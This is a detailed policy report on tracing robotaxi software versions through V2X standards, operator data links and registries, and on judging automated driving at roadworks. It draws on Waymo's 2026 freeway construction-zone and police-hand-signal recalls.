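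These omissions are easier to understand given who wrote the standards. Southwest Research Institute's *Connected Vehicle Standards and Related Activities* (2018), a paper for a group of US road agencies, reported that agency staff had not taken part in writing them, for reasons including budgets, expertise and limits on travel. Many states did not know what standards existed. SAE was unlikely to include a field for driving software when the public bodies most likely to want one had not asked for it. Robotaxis were also rare when the basic design took shape.

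### How pseudonym certificates protect privacy

A car that broadcast a permanent identity ten times a second would let anyone with a cheap receiver learn where its owner lives, works and sees a doctor. The designers of the US credential system therefore planned to give each vehicle about 20 pseudonym certificates for each week. The vehicle uses one for a few minutes, commonly five, and then switches to another. It changes its temporary ID and radio address at the same time, because keeping either would link the old certificate to the new one.

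The system also divides information between two organisations so that neither can match a certificate to a vehicle on its own. One knows which vehicle is requesting certificates but cannot read them, while the other creates the certificates without knowing which vehicle will receive them. A roadside unit has even less information, since it has only the certificate.

Changing a vehicle's temporary ID hides very little while the vehicle is within range of one roadside unit. The robotaxi in the example moves 1.3 metres between messages. If one ID disappears and another appears 1.3 metres further on at the same speed, they almost certainly belong to the same car. The change protects a car when there is a gap between roadside units. If the car leaves one junction under one ID and reaches another ten minutes later under a different one, it looks like any other car of its size.

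This stops a regulator from connecting the messages to a software version. Suppose the company has declared that a robotaxi ran release 47 all day on 14 March. The road authority has a trace of a vehicle crossing a red light at noon, but it can't tell whether that vehicle was the robotaxi, because the trace and the company's record have no identifier in common. A number-plate camera at the junction could link the two records, but it would remove the privacy that the certificates were meant to protect.

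This design protects robotaxis less than it protects private cars. A robotaxi that drives 15 hours a day and changes certificate every five minutes makes 180 changes a day, so with only 20 certificates for the week, it would use each one about nine times a day. A road authority that stored certificates from many junctions could link some of those sightings, but it would not know which robotaxi it was following, and the robotaxi would have new certificates the next week. European policy allows up to 100 certificates at a time, which makes reuse less frequent.

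Hiding a robotaxi's identity protects its passengers, because a full trace of the vehicle's day includes the start and end of every trip. Passengers have a much stronger claim to privacy than the company, which has a weak one because its vehicle drives on public roads with a company logo on its doors.

### Misbehaviour detection looks for false messages

V2X engineers use "misbehaviour" to mean sending messages that are false or that break the system's rules. For example, a stolen or faulty V2X unit could report a car that does not exist and cause real cars to brake. A regulator could easily take the term to mean bad driving.

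Receivers check messages for information that is physically impossible or conflicts with other evidence. If two messages sent a tenth of a second apart give positions 50 metres apart for the same car, it would have to be travelling at 500 metres per second. Two cars cannot occupy the same space, and a car that reports a position directly ahead should normally appear on the receiver's own radar or camera. A receiver that finds such a conflict can report it to a central misbehaviour authority, with the signed messages as evidence.

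If the authority decides that the sender is faulty or malicious, it can revoke the sender's certificates. The US design does this without publishing the vehicle's identity. The organisations that hold separate pieces of the link combine them to produce a short value that lets receivers recognise and ignore the device's remaining certificates.

How well this will work at scale is uncertain. In one of its assessments of J2735 over LTE-based radio, Iteris lists the mechanism for stopping bad actors from sending authorised messages as "unproven". In Europe, C-Roads left detecting misbehaviour by individual devices out of the scope of its 2023 security and governance document.

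Even a perfect system would check only the accuracy of a vehicle's messages, not how well it drives. A robotaxi that illegally overtook a stopped school bus would pass every check if it reported its position and speed accurately. A broken satellite receiver, however, could cause a robotaxi to lose its certificates even if it drove faultlessly.

It may be technically possible for a regulator to trace dangerous vehicles using the authority's power to link certificates, but this would turn a safeguard against false messages into a way of identifying drivers. Owners of ordinary cars would have good reason to object. The regulator would also learn nothing about software, since the linked certificates belong to a V2X device.

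### The standards have versions too

A roadside unit can read a vehicle's message only if both use the same bit layout. J2735 normally uses a compact encoding that omits field names. In the core of a Basic Safety Message, the receiver can identify bits 183 to 197 as the heading only because the standard assigns that position to the heading.

If a new edition made the elevation field one bit longer, an older receiver would read every later field one bit out of step. In the example message, it would read the heading of 90 degrees as 45 degrees, so a car driving east would appear to be driving north-east. The signature would still be valid, because the bits would be exactly those the car sent.

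A change made after the 2020 edition broke backward compatibility, although SAE International had tried to avoid this. In the 2022 edition, it retired unused fields by renaming them and keeping their place in the layout. It expected this to preserve compatibility bit for bit, since messages don't include field names. Another edition followed in September 2023. A year later, SAE International said the main reason for the 2024 edition was to restore backward compatibility with the 2020 edition, but it did not identify the change that had broken it. Equipment built to the editions between those two may therefore misread some messages, or send messages that other equipment misreads.

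The outer frame of a J2735 message identifies the type of message but not the edition of the dictionary, which makes such faults harder to diagnose. Investigators who find impossible values in an old log may have to ask the supplier which edition the car's V2X unit used. ETSI's messages begin with a protocol version number, which helps, but that number identifies only the message format and doesn't show which driving software the car runs.

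The American and European standards are both still changing. SAE International's *Minimum Requirements to Support Traffic Signal Priority and Preemption SET File* (2025) requires updated revisions of two J2735 messages, so knowing the edition of the main dictionary may not be enough. ETSI issued Release 2 editions of its awareness standard in November 2023, February 2025 and May 2026. A road authority that keeps V2X records for several years should store the edition of each standard with them and retest its equipment whenever a supplier updates the roadside unit software.

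## Getting version information to road authorities

The V2X messages in common use do not identify a car's driving software, so a road authority that wants this information needs another way to get it. Suppose a robotaxi drives through a taped-off street one morning. The city would want to find out before the evening rush which release the car was running and how many other cars on its streets are running it.

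Standards bodies could add a version field to the messages that cars broadcast. A roadside unit could ask a passing car for its version and get a signed reply. The operator's servers could send the version to the road authority over the internet. An official could also look up the version by number plate in a registry where the operator has filed it.

### Comparing the four options

To add a broadcast field, SAE International would define a short code of perhaps four bytes. Carmakers would program their V2X units to read it from the driving computer, and roadside units would log it. The code would add little to the length of a message, but would take a long time to reach most cars. ITU's *Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023), a draft report from the UN telecommunications agency, estimates that adding a feature to a vehicle takes three to five years and that vehicles last 12 years on average.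 If the field were agreed in 2027, many ordinary cars would therefore lack it until the 2040s, although robotaxi fleets change faster. Anyone with a receiver could read the code. It might also be wrong, because the V2X unit would sign whatever the car's network supplied.

A signed query gives better evidence than the broadcast field because the car replies using remote attestation, and it replies only to an authority entitled to ask. Both methods work only if the car has a V2X radio and passes a roadside unit.

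The operator link uses a connection that robotaxis already have. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the maker of a driverless car to monitor the car's status continuously over a redundant network. The company's server could send the road authority an hourly count of cars by release and district, or look up a single car on request. This would also work on streets with no roadside unit. The authority would see only the company's database records, which may be wrong after a failed update. The company could also forward each car's attested report for the authority to check.

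With a plate registry, the operator would file each car's software release with the licensing agency and file again after every update. The registry would have to keep old entries, because investigators usually need to know which version a car was running on a past date. A fleet of 3,000 cars with 26 releases a year would generate 78,000 entries annually, which is not many for an agency that registers millions of vehicles. A plate lookup works even when the car is parked, wrecked or without power. The registry could also supply the software version missing from California's notices of noncompliance.

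Companies may object to the paperwork of reporting software versions. California's DMV dropped a proposal to make operators of heavy driverless lorries submit every specific route because the lists would be burdensome to maintain as operations grew, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Version reports should be easier to maintain, since a company's update server could produce them automatically.

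| Option | Coverage | Delay | Privacy | Cost to the authority | Resistance to false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast field | Cars with a V2X radio, near a roadside unit | Under a second, after years of standards work | Poor; anyone can listen | High | Weak; the signature does not prove the version |
| Signed query | Cars with a V2X radio, near a roadside unit | About a second | Fair, if only the authority can read replies | Highest | Strong, except against relaying |
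| Operator link | The operator's whole fleet | Seconds to an hour; longer if a car is offline | Good for totals, poor for individual trips | Low | Weak alone, strong with attested reports |
| Plate registry | Every car whose maker must file | Up to a day with daily filing | Good, if officials must give a reason for each search | Low | Weak, but a false filing leaves evidence |

### A signed query, step by step

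Suppose a robotaxi approaches a junction at 30 mph and stays within range of the roadside unit for about 45 seconds.

1. The roadside unit sends a signed request with its location, the time and a new random number. It attaches a certificate that permits it to ask about configurations.
2. The car checks the signature, the expiry date and the permission. It ignores a unit whose certificate covers only traffic-signal messages.
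3. A protected chip in the driving computer signs the random number together with a configuration identifier, a short code computed from the software, hardware, map and operating limits in use.
4. The car encrypts the reply so that only the road authority can read it, and sends it to that roadside unit alone.
5. The authority's server checks the signature and the random number, then looks for the identifier on its list of approved configurations.

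If all this takes one second, the car moves about 13 metres in that time. The server logs the result if the identifier is on the list; otherwise, somebody should call the operator. Stopping the car automatically would be a bad idea, because a clerical error in the list could then block a junction.

The reply has to be short. In tests by Tangade and colleagues, a full report on every control unit took about 15 seconds to verify, and a car on a freeway at 65 mph would cross 600 metres of coverage in about 21 seconds. A single identifier with its signature and certificate would be well under a kilobyte, but if it did not match, the authority would not know whether the software, the map or something else was different.

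The chip also needs a way to sign without identifying the car. The maker could supply it with short-lived certificates, like the V2X radio's pseudonym certificates. The chip could instead use a group signature, which proves that some car in the fleet signed the reply without showing which one.

A genuine signature does not rule out cheating. A car running an undeclared release could forward the question over the mobile network to a car running an approved one, then pass back that car's answer. The random number would not prevent this, because the answer would be new. A strict time limit would help, but if the chip needs half a second to sign, a limit long enough for signing would also leave time for a relay. A robotaxi company would be foolish to risk its permit this way, and relaying is much less likely than an honest mistake.

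### How the query can fail

If 20 robotaxis pass the junction in an hour and 12 reply, the other eight may have no V2X radio or an incompatible one, or a lorry may have blocked the signal. The authority would not know that eight were missing unless a camera read their plates or the operator listed the cars that passed. With the plates or the list, the authority could find the versions through the registry or the operator link and would not need the radio.

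A state could require robotaxis to have V2X radios, but the requirement might conflict with federal law. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech notes that California's requirements for a two-way voice device and an indicator light may encroach on areas that NHTSA regulates. A radio requirement would raise the same concern.

An out-of-date list can also cause false alarms. Suppose a company installs a new release on 80 of its 800 cars on Friday evening, and the authority updates its list on Monday morning, two and a half days later. If each car passes 30 equipped junctions a day, the system will produce 6,000 false alarms over the weekend. It is more dangerous if the list still includes a release that a regulator has withdrawn, because every car running that release will pass the check. Keeping one list on a central server is safer than storing copies in hundreds of roadside units, and the list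 should distinguish unknown configurations from withdrawn ones.

The United States has no federal list of approved releases to check against. An authority there could use a list of releases the company has declared, with recalled releases marked.

The identifier can also expose passengers when few cars share it. If 800 robotaxis were spread evenly over the 24 configurations in the earlier example, about 33 would share each identifier, but real fleets are less even. The first stage of a rollout might include eight cars, four of them with the older map, and only one of those four might have freeway driving switched on. That car would have an identifier no other car shared. Anyone who could read the replies could then follow it from junction to junction, even if it changed certificates often, and work out where its passengers went.

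Encryption stops strangers from reading the replies, but not the authority's staff or someone who breaks into its server. The maker could give small groups of cars a shared code, so that each code covered at least, say, 20 cars. But this would hide the first cars to receive a new release, which are the ones a regulator most wants to identify. The regulator would have to get those details from the operator.

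### How many vehicles and junctions have V2X

Europe has the clearest figures on deployment. C-Roads' *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (2025) reports about 3,000 roadside units and 2.5 million equipped vehicles, or roughly 1% of the cars in the EU. A Toyota engineer gave the same totals at an event reported by Traffic Technology Today. Volkswagen built most of these vehicles, more than two million according to its *A milestone for greater road safety*. Volkswagen also reports roadside units throughout Austria's motorway network and V2X equipment on more than 1,000 German roadworks trailers. Equipment in these places is useful for warning drivers of hazards, but a robotaxi that stays on city streets may never pass it.

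US figures are less complete. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Deployment Tracking Survey* (2024), 47 freeway agencies and 57 state highway districts reported working with connected-vehicle technology, and most of them had roadside units. The survey summary does not give the number of units. Georgia had equipped more than 1,200 signalised junctions, according to METRO Magazine, so coverage depends heavily on the state.

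Few cars can communicate with this equipment. Blackman (2024) reported that Maricopa County, Arizona, received $19.6 million to connect 750 roadside units to about 400 vehicles. Some of those units are virtual, meaning they deliver messages without their own roadside radio. The county's project is one of three in a $60 million federal programme. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes readiness demonstrations in Texas and Utah in July and August 2026, with Maricopa's due later in the year. Some participating vehicles had factory-installed V2X, and others had add-on units. The demonstrations covered red-light warnings, signal priority for emergency vehicles and similar services, none of which needs software version information.

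China's industry ministry reported more than 8,700 roadside units in 2024, mostly in pilot cities. The country's new-car safety ratings now include V2X tests, but only a small share of new cars have a V2X radio.

Robotaxis might not transmit V2X messages at all. No US rule requires them to, and in 2023 NHTSA withdrew its 2017 proposal to require V2X radios in new cars. ITU's draft report distinguishes automated vehicles, which use only their own sensors, from connected automated vehicles, which also use V2X. Waymo's cars appear to be in the first group, since its public descriptions list cameras, lidar, radar and microphones but don't mention V2X. Baidu has tested robotaxis in China with roadside sensors and signals, so some of its cars have had suitable equipment, but a car can receive signal timings without broadcasting anything. There is no public evidence that any large robotaxi fleet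 routinely transmits V2X messages, so a road authority should assume that a fleet does not until the operator shows otherwise.

### The end of DSRC in the United States

Many older US roadside units use DSRC and are about to become unusable. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian radio, set aside 75 megahertz for vehicle communication in 1999. In 2020 it gave the lower 45 megahertz to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi, after finding that the expected DSRC services had not appeared in 20 years. The remaining 30 megahertz, from 5.895 to 5.925 GHz, is for C-V2X. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) set the technical rules and gave DSRC users two years to switch to C-V2X or stop operating.

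That period ends on 14 December 2026. According to an FCC licensing notice (2025), the authorisation for every DSRC roadside unit will then terminate, and the agency will delete the units from their owners' licences. Since February 2025, new applicants have been able to register only C-V2X units. The FCC's next open meeting is three days after the deadline, and its agenda, in *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)*, has no item on DSRC.

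The FCC is more flexible about DSRC radios in vehicles. Utah's transport department had told it that nobody could switch the state's units off remotely. The FCC expects owners to replace these radios or stop using them, and considers interference from the few that remain unlikely. But a car with only DSRC will soon have no lawful roadside unit to communicate with. C-V2X equipment that the FCC authorised under earlier waivers can stay in use.

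Owners must pay for the change from DSRC to C-V2X because the FCC refused to make Wi-Fi users or anyone else reimburse them. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Replacing DSRC Roadside Units With C-V2X Units* (2025) reports that upgrading 125 units on Interstate 24 in Nashville cost about $1.8 million, or $14,400 each. At that price, equipping 1,000 city junctions would cost $14.4 million, not including the radios in cars.

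The work is also slow. California's transport department, Caltrans, found that its test site needed new hardware, which was "quite challenging" to connect to existing signal controllers (Caltrans, 2025). It was still converting roadside units in May 2026 (Caltrans, 2026).

The smaller band also affects version queries. The Institute of Transportation Engineers told the FCC that 30 megahertz would probably leave no room for advanced services such as collective perception and manoeuvre coordination. The FCC replied that the band was sufficient for basic safety, and it gave safety-of-life messages priority. Software version queries would, rightly, have to wait behind collision warnings.

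### California's geofencing orders

California already has a fast link between local officials and robotaxi companies that doesn't use roadside radio. Under section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, published by FindLaw (2025), emergency officials, including police officers, dispatchers and other first responders, can send a company a geofencing message that identifies an area by address, junction or coordinates. They can use any commonly available method to send the message, which must include an initial duration. The law took effect on 1 July 2026.

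The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, though people often describe this as a rule that cars must leave within two minutes. If a fire chief sends a message at 2.00 pm, the company must issue the instruction by 2.02, but a car stuck behind a fire engine may take longer to get out. The DMV revised its definition of an avoidance area to match the statute after commenters objected that the draft went further. The agency's announcement, reproduced in Sierra Daily News' *California Adopts Nations Most Comprehensive Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, is still broader in tone. It describes a zone that cars inside must exit and others may not enter, with possible permit restrictions or suspension for violations.

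The statute requires the company to have a remote operator who is aware of all its vehicles on public roads and answers emergency calls within 30 seconds. It does not require the company to confirm that the area is clear or to identify the software in any car, but a company that can meet the operator requirements could also tell an official which releases are running inside the zone.

Local authorities also receive a written notice before deployment. It lists the ODD, the public roads the cars will use, the start date, the days and hours of operation, and a contact person. Adding the current software version to this notice would achieve little, because that information would be out of date after the next release.

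### The Mobility Data Specification

The Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a common format for exchanging data between cities and transport operators, offers a model for more regular reporting. Los Angeles created it in 2018 to manage rental scooters, and the Open Mobility Foundation, a non-profit that cities help to run, now maintains it. Operators' servers report where vehicles are, whether they are available, and when trips start and end. Cities can also publish rules through MDS, such as temporary no-parking areas. Version 2.0, released in 2023, added support for passenger services and delivery robots.

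MDS identifies individual vehicles but has no standard field for their driving software. Adding a release code would be simpler than changing a V2X standard, because MDS data passes between ordinary servers that their owners can update quickly.

Getting companies to use it is harder. Los Angeles could require MDS because scooter companies needed a city permit. In 2019 it suspended the permit of Jump, Uber's scooter business, in a dispute over live trip data. California cities have no equivalent permit for robotaxi companies, so a city would need the state to impose the requirement or the company to agree to it.

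The data collected through MDS can also be sensitive. A scooter rider sued Los Angeles over its collection of location records, and a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2022, partly because riders had already shared their locations with the scooter company. Even if the law allows a city to collect records of passengers' trips, it doesn't need them to track software versions. A daily count of cars by software release and district would be enough for most purposes.

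### Which option suits which authority

A city needs quick answers about its own streets and has few technical staff. A data link from the operator showing software version totals by district would suit it best, along with a contact who can identify the version in a particular car after an incident. Building a roadside query system would be a poor use of the city's money, especially if the local robotaxis have no V2X radios.

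A state that issues permits and registers vehicles is well placed to run the plate registry. It could make filing a condition of the permit and let cities and police search the records. The registry would be even more useful once individuals own autonomous vehicles. California's rules bar a manufacturer from letting the ADS in a customer's car operate on public roads until the car has certain validated updates, including those needed to comply with changes in traffic law. A registry would let the DMV check compliance with this rule without tracking anyone's movements.

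A national regulator has to cover every maker and every road, and it has the most reason to distrust a declaration, so it should ask for attested reports over the makers' data links and check the signatures itself. For privately owned cars, it could collect only the number of cars running each software release, and look up an individual car only after a crash or during a defect investigation.

There are strong reasons not to use V2X radio for this task. A software version changes every few weeks, whereas V2X carries information that is out of date within a fraction of a second. Robotaxis already have a data link that works across their whole service area, while roadside units cover a small part of it and cost thousands of dollars each. A road authority may also have to replace working equipment because the spectrum rules change, as happened with DSRC.

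Radio's one advantage is that the authority can choose when and where to check a car without warning the operator. That may justify installing a few roadside units at places where robotaxis gather, such as airports, if the cars have radios that can reply. If 5% of a fleet were running an undeclared release, testing only 59 cars at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But an inspector could also test 59 cars by cable at a depot, provided the inspector chose the cars and arrived unannounced.

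## Judging behaviour where the road departs from its standard layout

A regulator that knows which release a car was running still has to decide whether the car drove correctly. On an ordinary street this is fairly easy, because an investigator can compare the car's path with lane lines, signs and signals that stay the same for years. It is much harder where a crew has coned off a lane or a police officer is waving traffic through a red light. Waymo's robotaxis made mistakes in both settings in 2026, and the company issued three recalls as a result.

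### Unusual roads, temporary changes and people directing traffic

Some roads have a permanently unusual layout. At a diverging diamond interchange, a design found in many US states, traffic crosses to the left-hand side at one set of signals and returns to the right at the next. The general rule of keeping right does not apply there. Because the layout is fixed, however, an accurate local map is enough to judge a car's path, and a manufacturer can test its software on the interchange in simulation before each release.

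Temporary changes are harder to judge. A crew may close a lane with cones, shut a freeway ramp, or put both directions of traffic on one carriageway while it resurfaces the other. The map and the painted lines then show a layout that no longer applies. Drivers have to follow the cones, signs and barriers, which the crew may move several times in a night without recording where they stood.

A person can also override the layout. A police officer's raised hand takes priority over a green light, and a road worker with a stop sign can hold back traffic that would otherwise have right of way. These instructions may last only a few seconds and leave no trace on the road. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a "traffic break", in which a highway patrol car switches on its lights and weaves across all the lanes so nobody can pass. Drivers are expected to stay behind it, though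 no sign or marking indicates this. Hogan also asks what happens if the person waving a robotaxi through a red light is not a police officer.

The same movement can therefore be correct in one place and dangerous in another. The table covers the case of a car in the United States that crosses the centre line and drives on the left.

| Where it happens | Is it correct? | What an investigator needs |
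|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-way street | No | Any lane map |
| Diverging diamond interchange | Yes, between the two crossovers | An accurate local map |
| Roadworks with cones leading across the line | Yes, while the cones are there | The position of the cones at that moment |
| Crash scene with an officer waving cars round | Yes, while the officer directs it | Video of the officer's signals |

Software that never crossed a centre line would always pass a check against the map, but it would get stuck when a burst water main blocked its lane. Regulators want software that crosses the line when cones direct it to and otherwise stays on its own side. They can test for that only if they know where the cones were.

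### The spring closures and recall 26E035

Waymo described the first freeway incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it amended on 2 July. On 11 April, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into a construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. These were planned closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put "operational mitigations" in place, which included better awareness of freeway closures.

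On 18 May seven cars drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo found that the ADS had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving again after a meeting the next day.

A passenger's account from that week is more alarming. SFist (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, who wrote that his robotaxi sped up to highway speed among construction trucks, "blasted through cones" and drove away from the police. The timing and place fit the events of 18 May, although neither SFist nor Waymo's filing links him to one of the seven cars. The filing's chronology does not mention a police chase, but the eventual fix included a better response to emergency vehicles when a car may be in a construction zone.

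Waymo's safety board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation ADS, all able to use freeways without a driver. As in the flood recall, Waymo left the part number blank and named no software release. Its earlier filing on school buses, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), did identify the affected releases by date.

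The new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them more appropriately against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to let remote staff give more help to a car that entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June.

The dates in the two versions of the filing are not fully consistent. The original *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) has a submission date of 17 June but describes the remedy as still to come, although the rollout had begun the day before. Waymo probably wrote the text earlier. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), gives 12 June as the date of Waymo's report.

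Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the update. Waymo presumably kept cars with the old software off the freeways during those four days, but it does not say so in the filing. A regulator could check this with a list showing when each car received the update and when it next used a freeway.

### The autumn closures and California's restriction

The earliest event in Waymo's next freeway filing, recall 26E086, dates from 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the company reported eight closed-lane incidents between then and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three came after a 6 November software update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", a phrase from the filing that Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty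 Controlling Its Vehicles*.

Press reports disagree about when the last three cars entered the closure. California's DMV cited three robotaxis that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits Monday 9 November but not Thursday 5 November. The DMV and the recall filing are therefore probably describing the same three cars, though three cars may instead have entered on 5 November and be among the first eight events.

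The software was updated between 5 and 9 November, so only an entry on 9 November would show that the update did not keep the car out. Waymo reported three entries on 9 November in its own filing, so the update was not enough, whichever night the DMV meant.

Rivers reports that a day after those entries, a robotaxi tried to overtake California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, says this happened on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

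On 11 November, the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones. He added that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

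The public learned of the order only on 17 November. The same day, Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. If that wider pause began only then, the same software may have driven on freeways in Phoenix and elsewhere for six days after California judged it an imminent hazard. The DMV has no power over freeways in Arizona, and no report suggests that NHTSA ordered a pause.

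Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation ADS, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo had no final fix at the time, so the interim measure was to keep the vehicles off freeways. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo attributes the entries to "unusual circumstances" and reports no collisions or injuries. The company describes recalls as a standard part of refining its technology as it expands into more complex driving.

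No one was injured, but a crew in a closed lane may depend almost entirely on drivers respecting the cones. The filings list 24 entries between 11 April and 9 November. Whether that is a high rate depends on how many closures the fleet passed correctly, which Waymo has not published.

### The recall over police hand signals

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over junctions where a person directs traffic. The recall followed a collision involving a robotaxi. Claims Journal reports that the robotaxi obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

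The car seems to have interpreted the gesture correctly but stopped following the instruction when the officer went out of sight. A human driver who sees a lorry pull in front of a police officer assumes the officer is still behind it. The school-bus recall involved a similar mistake, in which some cars correctly stopped for a bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

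Neither fault would appear in a test that ends as soon as the car stops. A better test would hide the officer for five or ten seconds and check whether the car keeps waiting. It should also check that the car moves on once the officer has left, since a car that waits indefinitely will block the junction.

### What happened to the June fix

The DMV treats the autumn entries as a recurrence of the problem from May. That is fair from a road worker's point of view, but it doesn't show what went wrong in the software. The fix may never have worked properly, a later release may have undone it, or it may have worked only for closures like those in the spring, from which the autumn ones differed in some way that mattered.

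The lack of entries over the summer is some evidence that the fix worked at least for a time. Several cars can make the same mistake at one closure, so suppose the eleven autumn entries came from only four closures. If incidents occurred at a constant rate over the 138 days from 25 June to 9 November, the chance that all four would fall in the last 40 days is (40/138)⁴, or about 0.7%. This assumes steady freeway mileage and a complete list, but Waymo may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn, or begun its review at 1 October and left out earlier events.

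A later release could have unintentionally weakened the fix. Waymo had raised the priority of construction zones relative to other hazards, so an update that made cars more cautious about debris or merging lorries, for example, could have lowered that relative priority again. No public document shows which releases followed the June one or what they changed.

There are also reasons to think the situations were different. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that the June recall covered only the fifth-generation ADS. The autumn recall also covers the sixth, which has different sensors. Wilkins quotes the newer defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, with no mention of other hazards. (He credits the words to the DMV, but his link leads to the recall filing.) Perhaps the change to priorities worked and the cars still failed to recognise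 some closures, though that is a lot to infer from one phrase.

Waymo could largely settle the question by running the June release in simulation on sensor recordings from the closures in both seasons.

| June release at the spring closures | June release at the autumn closures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still enters | Enters or stays out | The fix never worked properly |
| Stays out | Stays out | A later release undid it |
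| Stays out | Enters | The autumn situations were different |

Recorded data are adequate here because the relevant decision is the one the car makes as it approaches the cones, before its path departs from the original. If the June release cannot process data from the newer sensors, the comparison works only for fifth-generation cars.

A regulator would also need the configuration of each of the eleven cars, the number of closures the fleet encountered each month on each release, and the occasions when remote staff kept a car out of a closure. Those occasions matter because part of the June remedy was operational. If a planned closure was missing from Waymo's records in October, cars may have encountered more closures than in July, even with equally good software. The regulator should therefore ask whether each of the eleven cars had advance notice of the closure it entered.

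### Checking a car's path against a lane map

In V2X, the MAP message describes the layout of a road. It belongs to the J2735 message set and usually covers one signalised junction. A roadside unit typically broadcasts it about once a second, alongside a Signal Phase and Timing message that gives the state of the lights.

MAP starts with a reference point, given as latitude and longitude. Each lane has a number, a width, a type (for vehicles, bicycles or pedestrians, for example) and a direction of travel. A chain of points marks its centre line, with each point stored as a distance in centimetres from the one before. The lane's entry can also list permitted manoeuvres, such as going straight on or turning right on red. It can include the lanes that drivers may enter from that lane and the group of signals that controls each movement.

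Suppose an investigator has a robotaxi's recorded positions, from its own log or from its Basic Safety Messages. With *x* as metres east of the reference point and *y* as metres north, the centre line of lane 3 runs from *A* (−12, −1.8) at the stop line back to *B* (−62, −1.8). The lane is 3.6 metres wide. The distance of a recorded position *P* from the centre line is

*d* = |(*x*B − *x*A)(*y*A − *y*P) − (*x*A − *x*P)(*y*B − *y*A)| ÷ length of *AB*

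For a car at (−32, −2.3), this gives 25/50, or 0.5 metres. The lane extends 1.8 metres either side of its centre, so the car is in lane 3. But if the car is two metres wide, its right side is only 30 centimetres from the line, and a position error of one metre could make it look as if a wheel were still in the lane when it had crossed the line. The method is therefore poor at detecting small drifts out of a lane, though it is good at identifying which lane a car is in.

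The investigator repeats this for every position and may find that the car went from lane 3 to lane 11. If MAP connects lane 3 only to lane 8 (straight ahead) and lane 9 (to the right), the map does not allow that movement. If a movement is allowed, the signal record shows whether the car made it on red. A computer can run these checks on thousands of cars a day, which makes them an attractive way to compare releases.

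Suppose a crew closes lane 8 to repair a pipe and sets out cones that lead eastbound traffic across the centre line into lane 11, which normally carries westbound traffic. One robotaxi follows the cones, and the check reports it for driving the wrong way. Another continues into lane 8, past the workers, and the check reports no violation. If a new release enabled the fleet to follow cones, the check would record the improvement as a rise in violations.

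MAP allows for some planned changes. A road authority can define a lane as "revocable" and use the signal message to switch it on or off, which suits a lane that reverses direction every afternoon. It could also describe lane 11 twice, once for each direction, and activate the right version. Somebody must have drawn the layout in advance, so this does not help when a crew moves its cones two metres overnight. Where the authority knows of roadworks, it can at least suspend the automatic check and send those cases to a person.

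The investigator needs to reconstruct the layout. The road authority may have a traffic control plan, a drawing of where the cones should go, but crews adapt such plans to the site. Photographs and traffic cameras help if they show the right moment. The car's own camera and laser recordings are often the best evidence. The investigator should ask for these raw recordings and not just the list of objects the software identified, which may leave out the cones.

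### Work-zone messages and feeds

MAP would have been little use at Waymo's closures even if the cars had received it, because freeway lanes are a long way from most signalised junctions. Engineers have developed two other ways to describe roadworks: a radio message to passing vehicles and a data feed on the internet.

The radio version is the Road Safety Message, which SAE International defines in its standard J2945/4. It can describe a lane closure, a lower speed limit or an incident, including where and when it applies. A roadside unit or a trailer at the worksite can broadcast it. The description can be precise enough to identify the closed lane, which a car needs if the lane beside it remains open. But a robotaxi without a V2X radio would not receive the message.

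The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) is a common format for internet feeds about work zones, which the US Department of Transportation helped to develop. Each entry gives the road and direction, where and when the work zone starts and ends, and its effect on traffic. It can also state whether each lane is open, closed or shifted to one side, and whether workers are present. Any company's servers can read a public feed over the internet, so a robotaxi fleet could use it everywhere without new equipment in the cars. Traveller information services in Arizona and the San Francisco Bay Area have published WZDx feeds.

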